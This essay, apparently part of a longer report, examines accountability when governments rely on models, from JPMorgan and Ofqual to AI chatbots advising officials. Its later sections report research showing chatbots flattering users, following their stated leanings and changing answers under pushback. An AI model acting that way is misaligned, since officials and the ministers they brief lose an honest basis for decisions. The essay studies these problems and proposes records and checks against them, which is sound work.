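| Case | What the model did | Safeguards at the time | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet Evaluation System | Mostly defended the war | Reliability study, analysts' internal reports | District advisors who lowered grades |
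| *The Limits to Growth* | Set an agenda but settled no policy | Published program, rival models | The modelers, in print |
| IIASA energy study | Defended nuclear expansion | Late documentation, in-house critics | The study's leaders, in print |
| China's one-child policy | Defended the limit and may have made it stricter | No independent ones | Local officials who missed birth targets |
| Bank models before 2008 | Informed trading, then took some of the blame | Backtesting | Mostly companies, through settlements |
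| JPMorgan, 2012 | Let traders keep buying | Independent reviewers, risk limits | Executives and the bank |
| Foot-and-mouth, 2001 | Informed the cull | Three modeling teams | The agriculture minister, for the whole crisis |
| Covid-19, March 2020 | Informed the change of strategy, then defended it | Several modeling teams | Johnson, under oath, after leaving office |
| West Coast rail franchise | Defended loans that officials had chosen | Outside review that skipped the loans | Some officials, through suspension |
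| 2020 exam grades | Carried out the policy, then took the blame | Tests on earlier results | Two senior officials who left |
| Birmingham football ban | Defended the ban and may have strengthened the case for it | Questions from the safety group | The chief constable |
| Industry Wales | Defended the closure | Light check by the reviewers | The minister and her officials, before the Senedd |
| Deloitte's welfare report | Probably did not affect the findings | Approval of specific AI tools | Deloitte, which repaid part of its fee |

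Nearly every case had some safeguard, so safeguards did not reliably prevent trouble. People tended to answer for what they had personally handled. A district advisor answered for a hamlet's grade and Ofqual's chief regulator for an algorithm, while the people above them who had set the targets mostly kept their jobs. JPMorgan and West Midlands Police are the main exceptions.

### Three kinds of failure

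JPMorgan's spreadsheet contained a faulty formula, and transport officials misread the prices in their rail model. A competent reviewer with access to the files and enough time would probably have found either mistake.

Other models worked but were unsuited to the questions people used them for. Value at risk could not show how large a bank's worst losses would be. Ofqual's model reproduced the national pattern of grades, as Gavin Williamson had asked, but it could not identify which pupil would have done unusually well in an exam. Checking the code more carefully does not help with this. Someone has to compare the model with its intended use, and the person who commissioned it should take part, because only that person knows what the answer is for. The Government Analysis Function calls this validation and distinguishes it from verification, which checks only whether an analysis meets its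 specification. JPMorgan's spreadsheet failed verification, while Ofqual's model mostly passed it but failed validation.

In a third group of cases, the model made no difference to the decision. Transport officials chose the rail loans themselves, and Welsh officials recommended closing a company even though Copilot's summary pointed toward reform. A better model would only have made these decisions easier to defend. A dated record of who decided what, and why, would have been more useful. The AQuA Book recommends logs that name the person who made each assumption or decision and the person who signed it off. With such a log, transport officials would have found it harder to tell their minister that the loans came from a calculation.

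A case can belong to more than one group. Correcting JPMorgan's formula would not have removed its managers' reason for wanting a lower number.

### Safeguards for the model

Outside checking works when the checker has the code and data. Keepin had IIASA's printouts and Eglen had CovidSim's program, but both finished their checks too late to affect the announcements.

When Britain's National Audit Office audited one department's accounts for 2020–21, it found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. It found them early enough that the department corrected them before publishing the accounts. Financial audits follow a fixed timetable, so officials cannot easily postpone the check until the argument is over. The National Audit Office's *What makes a super model* describes how auditors rebuilt an entire government model so that they could automate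 their tests of it. Checks inside departments are weaker because the second analyst who reviewed a model usually worked in the same team as the first.

Sensitivity analysis can overturn a result, as it did with IIASA's findings on reactors, or support one, as it did with Report 9's case against mitigation. The National Audit Office closely examined 12 examples of financial modeling in British departments and found limited evidence of detailed uncertainty analysis. Decision-makers generally received a single best estimate.

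Rival models did not expose the mistakes that Britain's epidemic modelers shared in early March 2020. Rival models also help only if leaders consider them. Liang had an alternative to China's one-child limit, but he could not make the leaders compare the two.

Limiting how much a model can affect a decision reduces the damage from a bad model but doesn't improve the model. The Basel floor on bank capital does this by limiting how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. Ofqual also limited its model by ignoring the grades it produced for very small classes, but this favored private schools. Any such limit requires an alternative to the model, which may have faults too.

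### Safeguards for accountability

A named owner gives people someone to question, but a government needs to name two, one for the model and one for the decision to rely on it. For the exam grades, those would have been Sally Collier for the model and Williamson for the decision. The owner must also answer to someone with power, as TSB's Carlos Abarca did to the regulators who fined him. In British departments, the top official is responsible for the quality of models but usually delegates this to the director of analysis. The National Audit Office could not identify a single body accountable for modeling standards across government.

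Publishing a model before a decision is made gives critics a chance to change the decision, but few of these cases had that safeguard. SAGE's minutes from March 2020 and the full details of Ofqual's method both came out too late for that. Some departments publish lists of their models, and the Ministry of Defence (2025) still updates its own. Outsiders can use these lists to find out which models to ask for, but not to learn how the models work.

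The European Commission comes closer to publishing in time, because its impact assessments accompany proposals that the European Parliament has yet to vote on. Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025) reviewed 143 of these assessments for the Parliament in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*. The Commission explained its assumptions and limitations clearly in 82 percent of them. However, the Parliament's researchers could get all the supporting studies for only 57 percent, and the Commission had not explained or published every model.

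Inquiries that can compel documents and testimony have produced the best records of who decided what. A Senate subcommittee produced one for JPMorgan and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry produced one for the lockdowns, but Sam Laidlaw's rail inquiry could not question officials about their accountability. Inquiries also come late and usually cannot punish anyone. At JPMorgan, the board and the regulators imposed the penalties. Without such bodies, an inquiry mostly produces a good record of what happened.

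### Sensitivity auditing, rule by rule

Sensitivity auditing means examining why someone built a model, what they left out and whose interests it serves, as well as how its inputs affect its results. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) proposed seven rules for it, and *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) restated them with new examples.

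1. **Check for rhetorical use of mathematics.** A large model can discourage criticism without adding evidence. An auditor asks whether something simpler gives the same answer, as Keepin's pocket calculator did.
2. **Hunt for assumptions.** The Dutch government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukemia power lines would cause, if they caused any. The institute estimated up to half a case a year, out of about 110. Later reviewers found 35 assumptions behind that figure, and the most influential ones had the weakest support.
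3. **Detect garbage in, garbage out.** Analysts may understate uncertainty to get a firm answer, or exaggerate it to block action. One study projected that the world could farm 438 million fewer hectares in 2050, although estimates of the area farmed today are uncertain by about 20 percent.
4. **Find sensitive assumptions before critics do.** Nicholas Stern, who led a British review of the economics of climate change, turned to sensitivity analysis only after others had challenged his estimates.
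5. **Aim for transparency.** Outsiders should be able to understand the model and rerun it. Saltelli and colleagues concede that a demand for transparency can also be a pretext for delaying a regulation.
6. **Do the right sums.** A correct calculation may answer the wrong question. The OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds, for example, treat education mainly as a means to economic growth. An auditor asks who might lose from a policy, and whether the analysis covers their concerns.
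7. **Analyze uncertainty thoroughly.** Analysts should vary all the doubtful inputs together, because changing one at a time can hide most of the risk.

An example shows why the last rule matters. Suppose a benefit goes to a million people at $100 a month for ten months, which costs $1 billion, and each of the three numbers could turn out 50 percent higher. Changing one at a time gives a maximum cost of $1.5 billion. If all three are 50 percent higher, the cost is about $3.4 billion (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

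Two auditors would probably agree on whether a model's code is public, but they could easily disagree on whether the model addresses the right question. Every model leaves something out, so a hostile auditor can always find a fault. When researchers listed about 30 calculation steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a nuclear accident, stakeholders largely rejected the model as a guide to policy. They may have been right, but a government that insures or regulates reactors still needs some estimate of that cost, and any replacement would also contain assumptions.

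The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) gives staff the option of extending a sensitivity analysis to sensitivity auditing when stakeholders disagree strongly about the nature of a problem. This is weak evidence that the method has persuaded outsiders, because Saltelli had presented it at the Commission's headquarters while working for the Commission's own research center (*Sensitivity auditing*, 2011).

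There is even less evidence of results. Saltelli (2017) acknowledged in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* that few applications existed. Lo Piano and colleagues describe audits of work on school tests, nutrition, water and food, and they or their coauthors carried out several of these audits. The auditors found plenty to criticize, but Lo Piano and colleagues do not report any decision that changed as a result.

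### The 2020 manifesto

In June 2020, with Covid-19 models constantly in the news, 22 scholars, including Saltelli and the historian Theodore Porter, published the manifesto *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* in *Nature* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020). They wrote that "politicians must not be allowed to offload accountability to models of their choosing".

| Principle | What it means | Their example |
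|---|---|---|
| Mind the assumptions | Vary everything uncertain at once | Estimates of future irrigated land then vary more than fivefold |
| Mind the hubris | Do not add detail for its own sake | A nuclear waste model had 286 parts, but one key input was uncertain by a factor of 1,000 |
| Mind the framing | Match the model to its purpose | US Army engineers justified beach projects with a model that was easy to manipulate |
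| Mind the consequences | Avoid false precision | Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths looked exact |
| Mind the unknowns | Admit ignorance | Anthony Fauci told a politician that no number could answer his question |

Saltelli and colleagues have a fair complaint about how people presented Report 9's number, but the report's whole range of estimates supported suppression. A minister needs to know whether the uncertainty could change the decision, and that may matter more than how large the uncertainty is.

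The manifesto relies on social norms for how people build and use models. It proposes no penalty for politicians who ignore these norms, so its advice is better suited to improving models than to stopping politicians from using models to avoid responsibility for their decisions.

The manifesto drew about 1,000 supportive tweets and some criticism from modelers, according to UOC (2020), the Catalan university where Saltelli worked. Saltelli had expected more criticism, because many modelers are committed to building ever larger models. Integration and Implementation Insights (2022) reports that he later brought the manifesto's lessons into a UNESCO book on mathematics in decision-making. This is evidence that researchers were interested, but not that governments used models differently.

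### The case for using models

The manifesto also praises models, above all those behind weather forecasts, which forecasters have tested millions of times against actual weather. But during the Second World War, when the economist Kenneth Arrow was a US Army weather officer, his group found that its month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance. In Arrow's account, which Saltelli retells, the forecasters asked to stop making them and learned that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

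Repeated testing kept people answerable, but few policy models are tested this way. Banks can compare their value-at-risk estimates with their actual losses every trading day, whereas China could not observe what would have happened after 1980 without a one-child limit.

Even an untested model can be better than private judgment, because other people can inspect it. Critics could change the costs in IIASA's energy study and see the reactors drop out of the results. Nobody could test the assumptions behind the rail committee's choice of loans, or behind the Treasury's warning against a short lockdown in 2020, because officials had not written them down in a form that allowed it.

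Ignoring a good model can also be expensive. A senior risk officer at JPMorgan dismissed a loss estimate that proved roughly right, and Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed a model's assumptions when they should have acted on the risk it showed. Critics who treat every model as a political weapon make it easier to dismiss good ones.

### When a safeguard gives cover

Calling a model "validated" should mean that someone has checked it for a particular use, but it can also end an argument too early. Reviewers gave the West Coast competition a green rating without examining the loans, and JPMorgan's traders had an approved model. Saltelli and colleagues cite the historian Naomi Oreskes, who argues that people can evaluate a model but never prove it true.

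The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board provides better evidence than these individual stories. It reviews draft impact assessments and gives each a positive opinion, a negative one, or a positive one "with reservations". Anglmayer and colleagues tracked its opinions on the 143 assessments in their study:

- On first reading, the board gave 19 positive opinions, 63 with reservations and 61 negative.
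- It then gave 46 of the 61 rejected drafts a positive opinion with reservations.
- It rejected five drafts twice, and the Commission went ahead with all five proposals. (One of them won approval on a third attempt.)

The board has no veto. In 2018 it admitted that under time pressure it sometimes gave a "conditional stamp of approval" to work that still needed substantial improvement. At least one proposal described an opinion with reservations as simply positive, which made the board's review look like a stronger endorsement than it was.

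The reviews still seem to have helped. Assessments that fully took up the board's comments scored an average of 3.7 out of 5 in the Parliament's ratings, compared with 3.3 for those that did so only partly, although careful officials may both write better assessments and take comments more seriously. The board publishes its opinions, so the Parliament's researchers could spot the mislabeled one. A reviewer's verdict should therefore appear with the reviewer's objections and the use for which the reviewer approved the model. The Government Analysis Function similarly recommends a short statement of the checks done on an analysis and its known limitations.

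### What famous failures cannot show

These 13 cases are well documented because something went wrong or because people fought over them. They are a tiny and unusual sample of the models that governments use, hardly any of which become famous. Nick Macpherson's review identified 484 business-critical models in British government, according to Government Business' *Making savings through smart forecasting*, and the National Audit Office later counted about twice as many. *Modelling for EU Policy Support* (Di Benedetto, Basyte Ferrari and colleagues, 2023) found that 40 of 118 Commission impact assessments published between January 2019 and May 2022 used models.

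Studying only failures can make a good safeguard look useless. Suppose a government has 1,000 models and independent reviewers check 900 of them. If 1 percent of the reviewed models and 5 percent of the others fail badly, nine reviewed models and five unreviewed ones will fail. Someone who studied only those 14 would find that most had been reviewed, even though review had cut the failure rate by four fifths.

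Models can also have faults that the public never hears about. The National Audit Office says it regularly finds errors in departments' models, and few of these errors make the news.

Case studies can show how a safeguard fails, for example when reviewers hurry to meet a profitable business's deadline. To learn how often a safeguard works, researchers would have to choose models at random, some with the safeguard and some without, and follow the decisions people made with them. The British and European surveys mostly recorded whether officials had documented, checked and disclosed their models. The National Audit Office did not judge whether any of the models it examined in detail was sound.

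## What carries over to AI advisors

Ofqual's grading model had one task, and critics could test how well it performed. But an official can ask the same AI chatbot to summarize interviews, assess a risk and recommend closing a company, and may get a different answer to the same question an hour later. Most of the safeguards for older models still help, but several have to change.

### How AI advice differs from an older model

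Chatbots' answers are hard to test. Jeni Tennison, who chairs a panel that advises the British government on responsible AI, writes in the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that testing is especially hard when public bodies have no collection of past questions with good answers.

A chatbot also gives reasons in prose, and it can give them for either side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. They made each model choose a side, then asked it to argue for each side in turn. On a scale where 4 means the argument followed the request completely, the arguments averaged 3.87. A persuasive memo from a chatbot is therefore not evidence that the opposing case is weak.

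The models differed much more when a user mentioned a leaning and asked for help thinking a question through. On public policy, three mostly followed the user's leaning. Grok 4.6 tended to push the side it had chosen earlier, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. Because all six could argue either side, Pradhan and colleagues attribute the difference to how each company trains its models.

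A department that changes supplier may therefore get different advice without knowing why. British departments have already changed supplier. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, the government's own chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in summer 2025, but by October the government was retiring it, partly because many departments could use Microsoft Copilot for free.

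New versions can also differ greatly from old ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares professional forecasters with teams of AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points in summer 2026. Both the bots' designs and the models behind them changed, but a department that tested an AI forecaster in 2025 would still have had a badly outdated opinion of it a year later.

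Many chatbots favor the user's view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of seven model families in which the models agreed with users who stated a wrong belief 64 percent of the time on average.

It is less clear that this leads people to worse decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, some of them after chatting with an AI. The AI gave 63 percent more arguments for the side a person already leaned toward than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they had chatted with the AI than if they had not. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected the reverse. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and discount it.

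This is reassuring when an official consults a chatbot before making up her own mind, but less so when she pastes the reply into a briefing. Her minister can't allow for any slant in the text without knowing that a chatbot wrote it and which answer she favored when she asked.

### Asking until the answer is right

Suppose a third of a chatbot's answers to a neutral question about closing a public body favor closure. An official who wants closure can keep asking until she gets an answer that supports it. The formula for spotting false references in Deloitte's report also applies here. If a share p of the answers favor closure, the probability of getting at least one in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five tries, this is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 percent.

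| Answers that favor closure | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 1 in 3 | 33% | 70% | 87% | 98% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

Anyone who wanted a different price from DRI's oil model had to change the elasticity, and a critic could then ask why. The official in this case changes nothing in the AI, and she can truthfully tell her minister that she asked a neutral question and that the AI recommended closure.

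The formula assumes she starts a new conversation each time. If she stays in the same one and complains about the answers, her odds are probably better, because models often change an answer when a user disagrees with it.

An official doesn't have to be dishonest to get answers from a chatbot that confirm their own views. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day organizing his thoughts with a chatbot, usually in four or five rounds. That is a reasonable way to work, but anyone who stops when an answer feels right will tend to stop at one that matches what they already thought.

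### Records that would expose it

The one saved answer looks reasonable. A reviewer who asks the same question once more in a new conversation will learn little, because the answer will favor closure again one time in three. Twenty new conversations would produce about seven answers in favor, enough to show that "the AI recommended closure" was misleading.

Even this fails if the official kept rewording the question until it reliably produced the answer she wanted, because the reviewer would then get the same recommendation nearly every time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the same problem in science, where a researcher can try many set-ups and report only the one that worked. Others can reproduce the result, but only because the researcher selected a set-up that gives it.

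Saving the final prompt is therefore not enough. The record has to contain:

- every prompt and reply, including the ones the official abandoned
- the name and version of the model, its settings, and any standing instructions or documents it received
- the date on which the official first wrote down a recommendation of her own

The software should keep this log automatically, because an official who repeats a question until she gets the answer she wants will not record the answers she rejected. The log will still omit anything she does on a private account.

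Without such records, arguments about AI's influence are hard to settle. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that seemed to follow a simple formula. Observers found that several chatbots suggested the same formula for fixing trade deficits, along with warnings that it was crude. AlgorithmWatch mentions the episode but concedes that nobody can prove a chatbot was involved.

An honest official can go further and report the spread of answers, for example that 7 of 20 favored closure. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) recommends this to researchers who use AI to label text, and advises them never to rely on one model and one prompt. Reporting the spread is the chatbot equivalent of sensitivity analysis, and takes little time or money.

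A department could also settle its questions in advance and put them to the next model its supplier releases, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that is not out yet. This would suit a yearly review better than an urgent decision.

### Opposite slants and second opinions

An official can also ask the same question twice, once as someone who favors closure and once as someone who opposes it. Pradhan and colleagues scored each reply in such a pair from −4 to +4, then calculated the average of the two scores and half the difference between them. In the invented closure example, a positive score would mean that the reply favors closure.

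| Asker favors closure | Asker opposes closure | Average | Half the difference | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | Follows the asker |
| +3 | +3 | 3 | 0 | Favors closure whoever asks |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gives no verdict |

Advice like that in the first row is no evidence for closure. The second row is harder to interpret, since the evidence for closure may be strong or the model may lean that way because of its training. In the experiment, 85 percent of the replies that argued one-sidedly against the user's position did not mention the model's own view.

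AlgorithmWatch ran a test of this kind by asking a chatbot to answer two emails of the sort an official might write about regulating AI, one from the office of a center-left German politician and one from the office of a center-right one. Both emails asked what "the evidence most strongly supports". The first answer favored strong regulation and the second favored caution, each with medium confidence. The emails also stated opposite worries, so the politicians' names may not have caused the switch. AlgorithmWatch did not find the switch every time, and its tests were small.

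In another of its tests, an argument for nuclear power scored 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to a university institute, and 0.58 when the prompt credited a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Many people would find the argument more convincing from an opponent.

Leaving the asker out of the prompt may also help. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of moral disputes and opinions with their replies to the people involved. The replies were more agreeable or more noncommittal.

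Asking a second model from another company is a weak check on factual questions, although it resembles the use of rival models in Washington and rival teams in the Covid-19 epidemic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. This rate was only two percentage points higher for models from the same company, so choosing a different company adds little independence.

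Polling more models does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the best one was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for a majority vote of all 15. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often chose a wrong one. An official would do better to check the law.

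A model from a second company is more useful on questions of judgment, where different companies' models disagree. If Grok recommends a policy and Claude declines to give a verdict, the official learns that the recommendation depends partly on which company made the model.

### Disclosure, named owners and written reasons

Disclosure is a weak safeguard by itself. AlgorithmWatch argues that a label saying AI helped write a document protects nobody if the only response it calls for is to "be aware". A useful disclosure describes what the AI did. In its own disclosure, AlgorithmWatch explains that one of the two authors used AI for research, argument and writing, while the other used it only to look for mistakes at the end.

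Still, even a vague label would have given Birmingham's safety group and Deloitte's client a reason to check the sources.

The practice of naming an owner for a model carries over with little change, because an official can answer for relying on a chatbot just as well as for relying on a spreadsheet. Taking responsibility for the chatbot itself is harder, since the supplier can alter it overnight. In *Algorithmic Government*, published by New Zealand's Maxim Institute, Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026) propose contracts that let a government inspect a model and move it to another supplier.

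Inspecting a model's internal activity could reveal things that a log of prompts does not contain. The model Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, but Pradhan and colleagues could still tell from that activity which side it chose when forced to pick one, with 88 percent accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53 percent. They could do this only with the three models whose makers had published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A department that buys access to a closed model cannot repeat the test unless its contract allows it.

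The practice of giving written reasons for accepting or rejecting advice carries over too, but a chatbot can now write those reasons. An official who has already accepted a recommendation can get a page of good reasons for it in seconds, and equally good reasons for rejecting it. Henderson and Scrimgeour suggest that officials record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This fits the evidence that doctors defer less to an AI when they form a view first. The record also lets a reviewer see when an official changed their mind and ask why.

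That takes time, and officials use chatbots largely to save time. A department could reasonably require it for decisions that are hard to reverse, but not for routine correspondence.

### The rules in late 2026

Governments agree that people remain responsible for decisions, though their rules differ more in what officials must do. Scottish guidance issued in September 2026 says that "people, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions", and warns against using AI where nobody can explain or properly review a decision (Holyrood's *National guidance cautions Scottish public sector on AI use* (2026)).

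Australia's guidance is sensible but mild. Its section on *Accountability* covers who keeps final responsibility, whether the decision-maker can override the AI, and what records exist of their reasoning. However, it says only that agencies "should consider" such arrangements, so an agency can follow the guidance without adopting any of them.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what government departments must publish about the algorithms they use, including AI. The published records name tools such as Redbox, but they don't show what a particular official asked or how the reply affected a decision.

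Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact before they use it, and to publish the assessment. For the two highest of its four impact levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive is mainly about administrative decisions that affect particular people or businesses, such as benefit claims, so it would usually not cover a chatbot's summary for a minister choosing a general policy.

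The EU's AI Act sets out the most detailed duty of human oversight. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override the output. Organizations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

This duty has not started. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that legislators postponed the high-risk rules in May 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The rules for a list of sensitive uses, which includes deciding who gets public benefits, now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products begin on August 2, 2028. General policy advice is not on the list of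 sensitive uses, so even then the duty will not cover most of the advice discussed in this section.

There is little evidence that officials follow such rules, and some suggests that they don't. AlgorithmWatch asked the German digital ministry for the prompts that Wildberger had used in his official role. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role, despite what he had told Die Zeit. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". AlgorithmWatch also cites research which found that many public employees were already using AI without documenting it.

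Canada has published a register of about 400 uses of AI across its federal institutions. This is an achievement, but the register lists the tools departments have declared, with little information about how carefully people use them. Tennison says her British panel "cannot provide assurance" that public bodies are acting responsibly.

Rules also depend on a government that wants to keep them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI in Government*, discuss an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that US officials planned to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. They argue that such a tool serves its sponsors' agenda and cannot provide objective analysis. Their essay is an opinion piece hostile to the Trump administration, but the history of models in Washington supports them on this point. If officials decide how many rules to remove before the software analyzes any, its output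 can only affect which ones they remove.

### When an official should defer

All these safeguards assume that human judgment is worth protecting. Where AI is as good as the best experts, a reviewer can do harm by overruling its correct answers.

The best evidence comes from forecasting. In summer 2026, professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Wilson still found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and that professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate test against forecasters with outstanding records.

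These results came mostly from specialized systems. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind them. The choice of system also matters. A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points per question.

Ministers also tend to ask what will happen if they adopt a policy compared with if they don't, which is a harder kind of question. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Researchers there expect gradual improvement but still rate AI below the best human forecasters on such questions.

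A correct answer to an "if" question can also mislead. Suppose governments mostly close advisory bodies in industries that are already shrinking. A forecast that output will fall after a closure may be accurate even if the closure causes none of the fall. At least one company tries to separate cause from coincidence by having AI forecast many combinations of circumstances, but nobody has published a study of how well this works.

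An official should give an AI forecast a lot of weight when the question will have a definite answer and the system has a good record on similar ones. If she departs from the forecast, she should have to write down why, as she would if she rejected a good statistician's advice. A forecast can estimate how likely a hospital is to run out of beds, but how much hardship is worth accepting to prevent that is a separate question, and no forecasting score measures whether an advisor is right about it.

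### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about how far such deference should go. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

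Their argument starts from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that a machine drives more safely than people do, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. The same reasoning could apply to preventing disasters or curing diseases. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

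Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic, but the company replied that Amodei had often called for human control of AI, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He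 accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

The executives' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, since all three say people should remain in control of society. But they all sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, so their statements are weak evidence of what their products will lead governments to do.

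Amodei's distinction is good and answers the self-driving car argument. People broadly agree on what a safe journey is, so statistics can settle who drives better, but they disagree about what a government should try to achieve. But advice falls between his two categories. An AI advisor that drafts a recommendation has only completed a task, and the minister who signs it still governs. If she signs every recommendation for a year, the advice may be excellent, or she may have stopped reading it. A reviewer could tell which only from her own earlier judgments, her reasons for changing them, and how the decisions turned out.
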